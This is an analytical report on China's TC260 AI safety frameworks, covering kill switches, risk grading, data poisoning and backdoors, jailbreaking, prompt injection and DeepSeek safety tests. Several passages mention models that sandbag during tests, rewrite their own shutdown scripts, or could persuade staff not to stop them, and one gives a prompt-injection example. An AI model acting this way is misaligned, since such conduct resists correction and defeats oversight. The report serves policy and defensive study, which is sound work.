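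Version 1.0 already contained some of this. TC260 told users in government, critical infrastructure, public safety and health to keep AI under human authorisation and not to rely on it completely for decisions. It also advised them to record and analyse cases in which staff reject an AI decision. Such records are useful because a very low rejection rate may mean that staff are approving decisions without looking, though it may also mean that the system is excellent.

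### What a shutdown mechanism needs

Framework 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit, for example when an agent suddenly sends far more payments than usual. One-click control lets a person stop the system immediately. Geopolitechs lists "kill switches" among the framework's technical measures. In version 1.0, TC260 asked only for efficient emergency controls on AI in key sectors.

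Neither device helps unless a person or monitoring program detects the danger in time. An automatic breaker needs a measurable warning sign and a suitable limit. If the limit is too high, the breaker reacts too late, but a limit that is too low causes false alarms that may lead staff to turn the breaker off. Models that hide their abilities during tests make the right limit harder to choose. Operators also need logs that the model can't alter.

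The model must also be unable to tamper with the switch. The incidents in version 3.0 show why a shutdown script is inadequate if the model can edit it. A separate control over the power supply or network connection would be safer. Even then, a model that could talk to employees might persuade one of them not to use the control.

Turning off one machine does not stop a model that is also running elsewhere. Operators therefore need to be able to find and stop every copy, which nobody can do for a model whose weights are public. They also have to cancel an AI agent's passwords and permissions, because programs it started on other computers may keep running after the model has stopped.

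Stopping the system must be reasonably safe. If a hospital or power grid depends on AI, a sudden shutdown could injure people, and operators who know this will hesitate to stop it. In version 1.0, TC260 told users in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. It also recommended emergency drills, which would show whether staff still know how to work without AI.

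Finally, somebody must have the authority and the willingness to act. A company that loses money with every hour of downtime may wait too long. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a legal "safety valve" for extreme cases, according to AI Safety in China. It would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou wants strict criteria to prevent abuse of this power and sees it as a step to take after China passes a comprehensive AI law. He acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs such a law.

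### How much priority extreme risks receive

Hong and Wang Yingchun, the Shanghai researcher, both consider the attention to extreme risks a major change. Hong writes that Framework 2.0 has "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy considerations, but this overstates the novelty, since version 1.0 already listed weapons knowledge and loss of human control as risks. Wang's argument is stronger because he emphasises that human control is now one of the document's governing principles. It was previously the subject of the last entry in a list of risks, and the change makes it harder for standards writers to overlook.

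CAICT reached a more cautious conclusion in a November 2025 report. According to AI Safety in China, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave high priority to risks that are serious, likely and already present in current systems. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries got medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Self-awareness and loss of control in future general-purpose AI got medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. For these risks, it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

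CAICT's ranking concerns what to deal with first, while Hong and Wang wrote about what policy should include, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But maturity is a poor reason to postpone work on loss of control, because a shutdown mechanism has to exist before anyone needs it, whereas a company can often fix a data leak after it happens. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes defences for AI as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult, which is a good reason to start early. The likelihood estimate also predates the incidents that TC260 reported in version 3.0.

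CAICT's report did not discuss nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons. AI Safety in China calls this surprising, because the think tank's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. Three days after the report appeared, the central government published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Its passages on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention AI. The newsletter suggests that the government may have mentioned chemicals simply to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted. Chinese agencies have raised the nuclear and biological risks elsewhere, so the omission is weak evidence that they consider them unimportant.

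Official language has become stronger since then. In its 2024 principles, TC260 promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In version 3.0, it added threats to human survival and development. The preface also says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether it will advance beyond their ability to predict and control it.

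Version 3.0 also calls for research on shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This goes further than listing such risks, but the document doesn't specify what the rules should require.

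## How risks are graded and matched with safety measures

The three categories in Framework 2.0 sort risks by kind, not seriousness. A false answer is an inherent risk whether a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours or a hospital's system gives the wrong dose. Framework 2.0 therefore adds risk grading, which places each application of AI on one of five levels.

Version 1.0 had no such levels. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, which has four levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and sets different requirements for each. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, TC260 did recommend in 2024 that China grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and require registration for those that pass a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or serve certain industries. But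 SESEC says version 1.0 contained only the concept of grading. The drafters added the factors and levels in 2025.

### Three factors and five levels

The grade depends on three factors. The level of intelligence is how capable a system is and, presumably, how much it does without human involvement. The application scenario is where and why the system is used, such as for advertising or surgery. The scale of use is how widely people rely on it. In SESEC's translation, the five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

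Two of the factors concern how a model is used rather than the model itself. The same language model can write product descriptions for one company and control machinery for another, so it has no single grade. Grading by use suits a hospital or a bank, which knows what it uses AI for, but is less helpful to the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't foresee every use.

Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025), a summary of the official announcement, says the framework "explores" grading strategies, which also suggests the scheme is tentative. None of these accounts reports a numerical threshold, such as how many users make a deployment large, or a rule for combining the three factors into one level.

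According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme. Ten thousand users is a small number for a shopping app but a very large one for a surgical robot, so a single threshold would suit one of them badly. But two regulators may grade similar products differently. For example, an insurer's chatbot that gives health advice could get one grade from a financial regulator and another from a health ministry.

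### Grading a chatbot, a triage assistant and a power-grid agent

The table grades three imaginary systems to show how much the grader has to decide. Framework 2.0 supplies the factors and the names of the levels. The ratings and grades are illustrative judgments, and a Chinese regulator might reach different ones.

| System | Level of intelligence | Application scenario | Scale of use | Plausible level |
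|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | Answers questions but can't change orders or pay refunds | Online shop, where mistakes are cheap and easy to correct | Millions of customers | Low |
| Hospital triage assistant | Suggests how urgently a patient needs care, and a nurse decides | Emergency department, where a mistake can delay treatment | A few hundred patients a day | Considerable |
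| Power-grid agent | Switches power lines on and off by itself | Critical infrastructure, where a blackout can kill people | A few dozen operators, but millions of households | Extremely serious |

Small changes in design or use would alter these grades. If the chatbot could pay refunds and change delivery addresses, fraudsters would have a reason to attack it, and "moderate" would fit better. The triage assistant deserves "considerable" only if the nurse really examines each patient. If staff in a crowded department accept nearly every suggestion, the assistant is in effect making the decisions, and "major" would be the better grade. An agent that only forecasts electricity demand and leaves the switches to engineers would drop at least one level.

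The grade also depends on how the regulator combines the factors. Suppose it scores each factor from 1 to 5 and gives the chatbot 2 for intelligence, 1 for scenario and 5 for scale. The power-grid agent gets 5 for intelligence and 5 for scenario, but only 1 for scale because few people operate it. If the regulator averages the scores, the chatbot gets about 2.7 and the grid agent about 3.7, so the grid agent misses the top level only because it has few users. If the regulator takes the highest score instead, both systems get a 5, which puts a shop's chatbot on the same level as a system that can black out a city.

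It would help to count the people a failure would affect rather than the people who use the system. The grid agent would then score 5 on every factor, and the chatbot would still average 2.7. Even so, the average could be low for a dangerous system that is simple and serves few people, such as a program that sets radiation doses in one clinic. When lives are at stake, the scenario should count for more than the other two factors.

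### The draft grading standard

On 25 September 2025, ten days after the release of Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading risks. It issued a draft for public comment on 15 July 2026, according to Mok's *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The draft came less than ten months after the invitation, which fits Sheehan and Singer's expectation that China would turn the framework into standards quickly.

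China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes how developers and operators grade AI applications. They first identify the kinds of risk an application poses by looking at its scenario, its capability and autonomy, and its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something automatically. They then grade the application by how likely and how severe the harm would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains, including the physical world, cognition and ethics.

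In a useful change from Framework 2.0, scenario and intelligence now help identify risks, while likelihood and severity determine the grade. Scale is no longer a separate dimension, but it should still matter because a failure that reaches more people is more severe. The five levels remain, with slightly different translations that run from "low" to "extraordinarily major".

Under the draft's rule for the overall grade, the highest and strictest level applies. This most naturally means that an application with several risks takes the level of the worst one. If the triage assistant poses a considerable risk of leaking patient records and a major risk of missing emergencies, its overall grade is "major". This reading works better than taking the highest score among the three factors, because a large number of users doesn't raise the grade unless they could come to serious harm.

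Developers and operators would grade their own systems, and they benefit from a low grade. China Briefing says regulators might later attach stricter registration, assessment or licensing duties to the higher levels, and it advises companies to design products for a target level. Doing so could improve safety, for instance if a hospital adds a nurse's review to stay below "major". But the hospital could also describe a review that nurses rarely have time to do, so the reliability of a grade depends on how well it is checked.

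No public record shows that the draft has become a final standard. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* lists it as in consultation and, like China Briefing, gives 13 September 2027 as the closing date. China Briefing takes the fourteen-month comment period as a sign that TC260 expects many comments from industry. It is more likely that the year is an error for 2026, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out. If so, the comment period is already over.

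TC260 has started the sector-specific work that Framework 2.0 called for. In July 2026 it sought participants to draft documents on AI application security in finance, healthcare and broadcasting. A healthcare document could settle some of the questions about the triage assistant, such as how many patients count as a large number.

### How the grade relates to the measures

Readers can use a risk's category to find its remedies in the document, and a company should use an application's grade to decide how strictly to apply them. For example, both the shop and the grid operator should check their training data, but the shop may only need to check a few samples, while the grid operator should have independent experts test the whole system.

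In version 3.0, TC260 explicitly calls for risk to be graded by scenario, intelligence and scale before measures are matched to it. CCTV News reported that version 3.0 puts more emphasis than earlier versions on fitting measures to the level of risk. This suggests that version 2.0 linked grades to measures fairly loosely in 2025, and that a company that had worked out its risk grade still had to decide for itself what to do differently.

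### Poisoned training data from entry to guidelines

Poisoned training data is a common risk that can be traced through the whole document. An attacker poisons a model by planting false or misleading material where a developer will collect it, such as on a website or in a public dataset. A model trained on this material may become less accurate in general. It may also acquire a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a request contains a particular word or phrase.

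Suppose the online shop trains its chatbot on past conversations between customers and staff. An attacker gets into the archive and adds several hundred invented conversations in which an employee sends customers to a fake refund page. The chatbot may learn to send customers there too.

Version 1.0 lists poisoning among the inherent risks, under data. Version 3.0 broadens the entry to cover attackers who alter the documents, web pages or stored memories that a system consults after its release. In the shop's case, an attacker could edit the returns policy that the chatbot looks up, without retraining the model. Cleaning the training data would not prevent this.

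The countermeasure in version 1.0, available in English as AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, is to use truthful, accurate and diverse data from legitimate sources and to filter out false or biased material. This works well against careless data collection but less well against a deliberate attack. The invented conversations are polite, legal and on topic, so a filter for forbidden content will let them through. The shop would do better to control who can write to the archive and to compare it with older copies.

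The life-cycle guidelines in Framework 2.0, which Jiang describes as a move away from "a static list of risks", cover the rest. Several of the measures that Geopolitechs mentions help against poisoning but also serve other purposes.

During development, restoring an earlier version of the model helps only if that version predates the attack, so the developer also needs a record of which data went into each version. Version 3.0 of the framework lists the lack of such records as a separate risk.

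The recommended check of third-party tools at deployment has limits. If the shop bought its chatbot from a supplier, it probably can't inspect the training data. It can still ask about refunds in many ways before launch and check every web address in the answers. This would probably expose the fake refund page, but not a backdoor whose trigger nobody thinks to try.

During operation, staff can use the shop's logs to find out when the chatbot first gave the false address and which customers received it, but the logs won't prevent the fraud. In everyday use, customers are safer if they check the address before entering bank details, though the shop can't rely on them to do so.

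Only the development-stage measures deal with the poisoned data directly. The later ones mostly help people notice and limit the damage, so tests for poisoning are especially valuable. China still lacked such tests a year after Framework 2.0. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a data and technology centre of the CAC, told CCTV News in September 2026 that regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

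### The safety assessment system

Wang's complaint concerns one of the main governance measures in Framework 2.0, a national system for assessing AI safety. LexisNexis reports that version 1.0 had already proposed a system for testing and assessing the risk levels of AI. Sheehan and Singer think good evaluations matter a great deal to China's approach because they could make advanced AI safer without heavy regulation. Tests are also much quicker to revise than laws.

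Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV News that companies should assess themselves, outside organisations should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. Evaluators should also change the content and settings of the tests as the technology develops. For the triage assistant, the hospital might propose a grade, an independent laboratory could test the system on past cases with known outcomes, and officials could re-examine a sample of hospitals. The hospital knows its system best but benefits from a low grade. The laboratory has less reason to favour a low grade, unless it depends on the hospital for further business. Officials can demand corrections but have time to check only a few cases.

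All three would need tests that work, but testing methods are still immature. A growing number of Chinese organisations evaluate AI, but Sheehan and Singer think China is behind the United States in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. CAICT says traditional management methods don't fit AI well.

Risks are hard to grade partly because test results may not carry over to real use. A triage assistant that does well on tidy written cases may do much worse with a frightened patient who describes his symptoms badly. "Level of intelligence" also has no agreed unit. A model can be excellent at mathematics but poor at noticing that it lacks information, which a single score would not show.

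Rare disasters are even harder to assess. Suppose the power-grid agent runs for 100 simulated days without causing a blackout. If its true failure rate were 3% a day, the chance of this happening would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The test can't confidently rule out a failure rate of almost 3%, which would mean about ten blackouts a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 days without a failure. A simulator can run that many, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently on the real grid.

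This is a problem for the draft standard, which relies partly on the likelihood of harm. Likelihood is easiest to estimate for the chatbot, which makes small mistakes every day, and hardest for the systems where the grade matters most. A cautious regulator would grade those systems mainly by severity and lower the grade only on strong evidence.

Supervised trials can provide some of that evidence. Version 3.0 has a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under official supervision, with limits on possible damage. The hospital could run its assistant alongside the normal procedure for several months and compare the assistant's suggestions with the nurses' decisions before anyone relied on it.

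### Sharing information about risks

Reports of real incidents also provide evidence of how often systems fail and in what way. Framework 2.0 recommends shared risk databases, and Sheehan and Singer note that it also calls for countries to exchange information about new AI threats. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV News that industry bodies could collect examples of good practice and pass incident reports to organisations that use AI and to security companies.

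For poisoned data, a quick warning could be very effective. If one developer finds altered files in a public dataset and names them, others can check whether their models were trained on them. CNCERT/CC already does similar work for ordinary software flaws, so China could build on that service.

Companies have reasons not to report incidents, however. A shop that reports a poisoned chatbot may lose customers and attract regulators' attention, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. Details published too early can also help other attackers. Anonymous reports and a delay before publication would reduce both problems within China. Exchanges between countries are more sensitive, because an intelligence service would like to know about weaknesses in the software that runs another country's power grid.

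## Jailbreaking and the misuse of models

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, someone asks a chatbot to write a message that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and when it refuses, they reword the request until it complies. The Chinese word, *yueyu* (越狱), literally means escaping from prison. Both the English and Chinese terms were used earlier for removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a smartphone.

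Developers train a model on examples of requests it should refuse, and it becomes likely to refuse anything that resembles them. Jailbreaks are possible because a request with the same meaning but a very different form may not resemble those examples enough. The developer can add that request to the next round of training, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the next unusual one. Filters outside the model can make similar mistakes, but they are still worth having because an attacker then has to get past both.

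### Prompt injection, adversarial examples and ordinary misuse

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, an office worker might ask an AI assistant to summarise her inbox, where one message tells the assistant to forward her contracts to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. The output may not be forbidden, since forwarding contracts is a normal task for an office assistant.

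An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Researchers first studied these in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake one object for another. A jailbreaker, by contrast, usually wants a correct answer, because faulty instructions for breaking into a computer are useless.

Much misuse requires no jailbreak. A fraudster and a bank employee might both ask for the same polite letter from a bank about a change of account details, and a safeguard that sees only the request cannot reliably tell which of them sent it. Criminals can also use a model that has no safeguards, including a downloaded model from which someone has removed them.

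Even specialists find some of these boundaries hard to draw. The network equipment company Cisco originally put jailbreaking and prompt injection under separate objectives in its classification of AI attacks, then merged them. According to Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, five researchers asked to classify the hardest cases would probably give different answers. Security teams have good reason to test for both together, since the same wording can often serve either purpose. The distinction still matters when a company responds to an attack. It can suspend a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its chatbot, but suspending the victim of a prompt injection would be pointless, so it should limit what the assistant can do without the user's approval.

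### Where the framework covers jailbreaking

The official English text of version 1.0 does not contain the terms "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", but several of its entries cover part of the problem under other names.

TC260 lists adversarial attack as an inherent risk, describing attackers who use "well-designed adversarial examples" to mislead or manipulate models, "causing incorrect outputs" and possibly a breakdown. This fits a model misreading an altered road sign better than a jailbreak, because the harmful answer a jailbreaker gets may be correct. The entry on robustness mentions "malicious interference and inductions", where "inductions" probably means enticing a model into bad behaviour. The entry on data leakage includes "deceptive interactions", which would cover a user who talks a chatbot into revealing someone's personal details.

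The risk closest to jailbreaking is listed among the framework's application risks, under information and content safety. TC260 warns there that a model may produce illegal or damaging information when users enter harmful content and the system lacks "robust security mechanisms". This covers jailbreaks, but it applies equally to a chatbot that answers a harmful question the first time it is asked. TC260 treats both as failures of protection and doesn't discuss users who deliberately defeat a protection that normally works.

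Framework 2.0 also appears to cover jailbreaking mostly by implication. Sheehan and Singer, Geopolitechs and SESEC all describe the 2025 changes without mentioning it. However, Sheehan and Singer quote the warning that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through a model, which they could do by jailbreaking it, and Geopolitechs lists adversarial training among the technical measures. A developer looking for advice on jailbreaking would therefore have to combine the framework's recommendations on adversarial attacks, harmful content and crime.

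A separate entry for jailbreaking could have clarified what developers and the companies running AI services should each do about it. If jailbreaking counts as an adversarial attack, it is an inherent risk and mainly the developer's problem. The company running the service shares responsibility if it is instead treated as harmful content or crime, which are application risks. A hospital that buys a chatbot could reasonably assume that its supplier has dealt with jailbreaks, while the supplier assumes that the hospital will filter and monitor what users type.

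Version 3.0 deals with jailbreaking more directly, describing attacks that get around a model's protections. Its appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up fourteen pages in English, compared with four for the appendix on risk grading. Agents make prompt injection much more dangerous because they read material from strangers and can act on it.

### What the countermeasures can and can't stop

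The table lists measures from the first two versions that could help against jailbreaking or misuse. Those from version 2.0 are in Geopolitechs' summary.

| Measure | Version | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development standards | 1.0 | Weaknesses that developers find before release | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
| Protection from interference and tampering during operation | 1.0 | Outsiders who alter the model | Customers who only type messages |
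| Checks on the output of personal and important data | 1.0 | Leaks of private data, even after a jailbreak | Other harmful output, such as malicious code |
| Removal of functions that people might abuse | 1.0 | Requests that have nothing to do with the service | Abuse of functions that the service needs |
| Tracing of end use | 1.0 | Repeated misuse by a known customer | First offences and stolen accounts |
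| Adversarial training | 2.0 | Known attacks and close variants | New kinds of attack |
| Checks on third-party tools | 2.0 | Weak points through which attackers reach an agent | Attacks through the conversation itself |
| Logs | 2.0 | Misuse that staff investigate afterwards | Harm done before anyone reads the logs |
| Watermarks | 2.0 | AI-generated content that passes as human work | Content that someone has stripped of its mark |

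Adversarial training is the measure aimed most directly at jailbreaks. Developers attack their own model, collect the attempts that succeed and train the model to refuse them. This can make a model much harder to jailbreak, but the training has to continue after release because users will find attacks the developers missed. The training can also make a model too cautious. A nurse who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous needs an answer, even though the question resembles one from somebody planning a poisoning. Developers should therefore measure wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks.

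Removing functions is cruder but often more reliable. An online shop's chatbot that can only choose among approved answers about deliveries and refunds can't write malicious code, whatever a customer types. This defence is harder to apply to a general assistant, because people want it to write all kinds of text and software. The advice in version 1.0 to keep a service within its "preset scope" therefore works best for narrow products, which are usually the least attractive to criminals.

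The closing table of version 1.0 pairs some risks with odd remedies. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, TC260 lists only one technical measure, protecting the model from interference and tampering. This would keep intruders from altering the model, but customers could still ask it for help with an attack. TC260 lists more suitable remedies for ordinary crimes such as drug dealing, namely removing functions that people might abuse and tracing end use.

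None of these measures sets a passing standard. Version 1.0 tells developers to test regularly, define the scope in advance, combine manual and automated methods, and write detailed reports. It also tells them to assess how well a product tolerates outside interference and to inform service providers and users of the limits. But developers decide which attacks to try and how many may succeed. A company that tested its chatbot with twenty insults and one that hired specialists for a month could both say they had followed the advice.

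A useful pass mark would have to specify more than a percentage. Testers would need a set of attacks that developers haven't seen, or developers could train the model to refuse exactly those. They would also need to fix the number of attempts, decide who judges the answers and limit wrongful refusals, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise be counted as the safest. The attacks would also need to be replaced regularly, which is hard to write into a document that appears once a year.

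Outside the framework, CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, offers assessments that could fill part of this gap. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models, scheduled the tests for June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publish results. One of the programme's five categories includes the safety of models that write software. A certificate gives companies a commercial reason to take part, but a company that expects a poor result can choose not to register, so the published results may make Chinese models look safer than they are.

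According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least twelve leading companies have also written their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks. These describe the tests and protections the companies intend to use as their models become more capable. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The frameworks can be more specific than Framework 2.0 because each covers one company's models, but that company also decides what counts as good enough.

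### Cybercrime and fraud

Version 1.0 covers cyberattacks in two separate entries. The first, among the cyberspace risks, covers fairly ordinary crime, including phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files) and other attacks that rely on deception. The second, on dual-use technologies, is mostly about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it also includes "cyber weapons" that automatically find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of targets. TC260 evidently saw a difference between criminals using better phishing emails and a program that could attack thousands of networks.

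The difference is real, but both begin with similar requests to a model. Security staff look for weaknesses in programs every day so that they can repair them. A model that always refused such requests would hinder defenders, many of whom work for small organisations that can't afford specialists. As with weapons knowledge, one solution is to give verified professionals more access than anonymous users, though this makes stolen accounts more valuable.

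In late 2025, AI Safety in China reported that CAICT had evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. This weakness is unsurprising in models built to help with code, but it is worrying because hackers would find these models the most useful.

Instead of jailbreaking a well-protected model, criminals can use one without safeguards. CAICT's November 2025 report describes KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for hackers that spread on the software-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and took less than five minutes to install. ChinAI compares this account with an outside analysis that found KawaiiGPT and a similar tool, WormGPT 4, technically underwhelming but helpful to low-level hackers. At that time, criminals could easily get a model without safeguards, but it was considerably worse than the best models with safeguards, so protecting strong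 models was still worthwhile.

That argument becomes weaker as freely available models improve. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says that AI has made cyberattacks much more automated, larger and more intelligent, which is changing the balance between attackers and defenders. Version 1.0 had already warned that AI could automate attacks and make them easier to launch and harder to defend against.

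Fraud is different because the model's output is often harmless on its own. A convincing letter, a translated message or a friendly conversation becomes part of a crime only when the fraudster uses it on a victim, so even a model that nobody could jailbreak would help with some of this work. Monitoring is more likely to catch it, since few customers ask for four hundred slightly different letters from the same bank. In version 1.0, TC260 recommends that service providers monitor risks in real time and reserve the right in their contracts to end a service when they detect misuse.

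Other companies can act after a model has produced the text or image. ChinAI reports that the Chinese news platform Jinri Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items in 2024. Most of these were probably spam rather than fraud, and the figure doesn't show how much the platform missed. But a platform can see when a thousand accounts post the same story, which the model's developer usually can't. Banks have a similar advantage because they can see the payments.

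### DeepSeek's tests with and without external controls

Two days after the launch of Framework 2.0, the journal Nature published DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, with a long safety report in the supplementary material. The report is unusually helpful because DeepSeek tested the model with and without the external controls used in its own service. Those controls check what users type against a list of keywords. A second model then reviews the suspicious conversations and decides whether to withdraw the answer.

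On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1 scored 58% by itself and 96% with the external controls. The 58% score somewhat exaggerates the danger, because R1 did particularly badly on requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. On most of the other public tests, it did about as well as leading American models of the time. DeepSeek concluded that the model alone was moderately safe, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and that the controls raised its safety to a superior level.

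To test jailbreaking, the researchers took 1,120 questions of their own, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects such as discrimination and crime. They combined these with prompts from a collection of more than 2,200 jailbreaks and tested them on several models. Another AI model sorted the responses into safe answers, unsafe answers and refusals. Every model gave a smaller share of safe answers to the jailbreak versions than to the original questions. The share fell by about 34 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the problem was not specific to Chinese models.

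R1 with its external controls rejected roughly four-fifths or more of the disguised questions, as did OpenAI's o1. These controls protect the public, but they don't enable the model itself to recognize what is wrong with a request and explain it. They may also reject innocent questions that look suspicious, and they work only where somebody runs them. A hospital that downloads R1 gets the model without DeepSeek's controls, so the company advised others who offer the model as a service to add comparable ones.

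R1 is now an old model, and its exact scores are a poor guide to its successors. The comparison still shows how much a safety score can depend on the system around a model. A regulator who tests DeepSeek's app and a researcher who tests the downloaded weights could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe and the limits of content tests

In the same week, Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they had trained further on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips to make it safer. DeepSeek does not appear to have been directly involved.

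The developers tested the model on 14 kinds of common threat, including toxic language, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. It blocked nearly all of these requests when users made them openly, but just over 40% when users disguised them. Huawei gave the model an overall score of 83%, which it said was 8 to 15 percentage points better than several other models, including the original R1. The new model lost less than 1% of R1's performance on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

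The overall score of about 83% greatly understates the problem with disguised requests. If it is a weighted average of about 100% for open requests and about 40% for disguised ones, open requests make up roughly 72% of the weight (0.72 × 100 + 0.28 × 40 ≈ 83). With equal weights, the score would be 70%. For a buyer concerned about determined attackers, only the 40% matters, because such attackers don't mix their attempts with open requests in fixed proportions.

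The gap shows that the model had learned to recognise forbidden requests mainly in their usual form. The harmful content was much the same in both tests, but the model often failed to recognise it when the request was disguised. More training on undisguised requests would hardly help, since the model already refused nearly all of them.

A content test with openly worded questions can therefore give a nearly perfect result for a model that fails most of the time under attack. Such a test is still worth running, because most users never try to jailbreak anything, and a chatbot that insults them or gives criminal advice on request is plainly defective. But a pass provides very little evidence about misuse by people who make an effort. China's national standard for generative AI services makes content tests part of the safety assessment, and CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic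 of China* notes that an appendix gives reference methods for assessing services. How much a pass shows about resistance to jailbreaking depends on whether the testers disguise any of their questions.

The model's developers reported these figures and had every reason to present it favourably, so the weak result is more believable than the strong one. Publishing the weak result was also useful, because reporting only the 83% would have given customers a false sense of security.

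### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

A success rate per attempt also makes safeguards look stronger than they are, because attackers can try again. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have only about a 7% chance of success, since the chance of all ten failing would be 0.93 to the power of 10, or about 48%.

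By the same calculation, a model that blocks 40% of jailbreaks would block three attempts in a row only 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). But real attempts aren't independent. A model may block some requests almost every time, however they are phrased, and allow others almost every time, so the true figure could be considerably higher. It could also be lower, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works.

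Monitoring is important because a company can't ensure that its model refuses every harmful request, but it can notice nine refusals in a row and suspend the account. The attacker then needs a new account, which takes time, may cost money and may require proof of identity. The logs that Framework 2.0 recommends would help here only if software checks them continuously, since logs that somebody reads a month later will mainly help the police.

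### Chinese monitoring in 2026

Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, now regularly tests models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, whose first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and is the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It tracks cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

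Independent tests of this kind solve two problems with the results from DeepSeek and Huawei. The developers no longer judge their own models, and every model gets the same tests. Repeating the tests also shows whether safeguards are improving. However, the platform's four areas don't include fraud or politically sensitive content, which Framework 2.0 covers, so a model could do well on its tests and still be very useful for committing fraud.

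The report on the first quarter of 2026, released in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. This difference is plausible because a developer can reduce misuse by collecting harmful requests and training the model to refuse them, then measure the result within days. Loss of control involves what a model does over a long task, perhaps when nothing indicates that it is being monitored, so there is no simple list of requests to refuse.

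In its August update, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. If the new version used harder tests or a different formula, the change in method could explain part of the rise.

Risk can rise even as safeguards improve, because the harm from a successful jailbreak depends on what the model can do. Suppose a developer halves the share of harmful requests its model answers, from 20% to 10%, but the new model is five times as useful to an attacker. The expected harm from the same number of requests would be two and a half times as large. Safeguards have to improve as fast as abilities to keep the risk constant, and faster if the number of attackers grows.

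Some Chinese developers have begun to limit misuse in other ways. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, and in October it reported that Moonshot AI had curbed the help its Kimi models give with cyberattacks. A staged release gives a developer time to find jailbreaks while relatively few people have access, and it is most useful before the weights become public.

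## Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, filter or repair the copies that other people run. A copy downloaded in March will still have the same weaknesses in December, even if the developer has since fixed them.

Users can run open-weight models without the provider's filters, which can greatly change how the models behave. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

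When an open-weight model is very large, some control over its use passes from the developer to hosting companies. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). It is far too large for a home computer, so most users will rent access from a hosting company, which can filter and monitor requests much as the developer would. But a well-funded criminal group could rent servers and install the model itself, and smaller models can run on a laptop.

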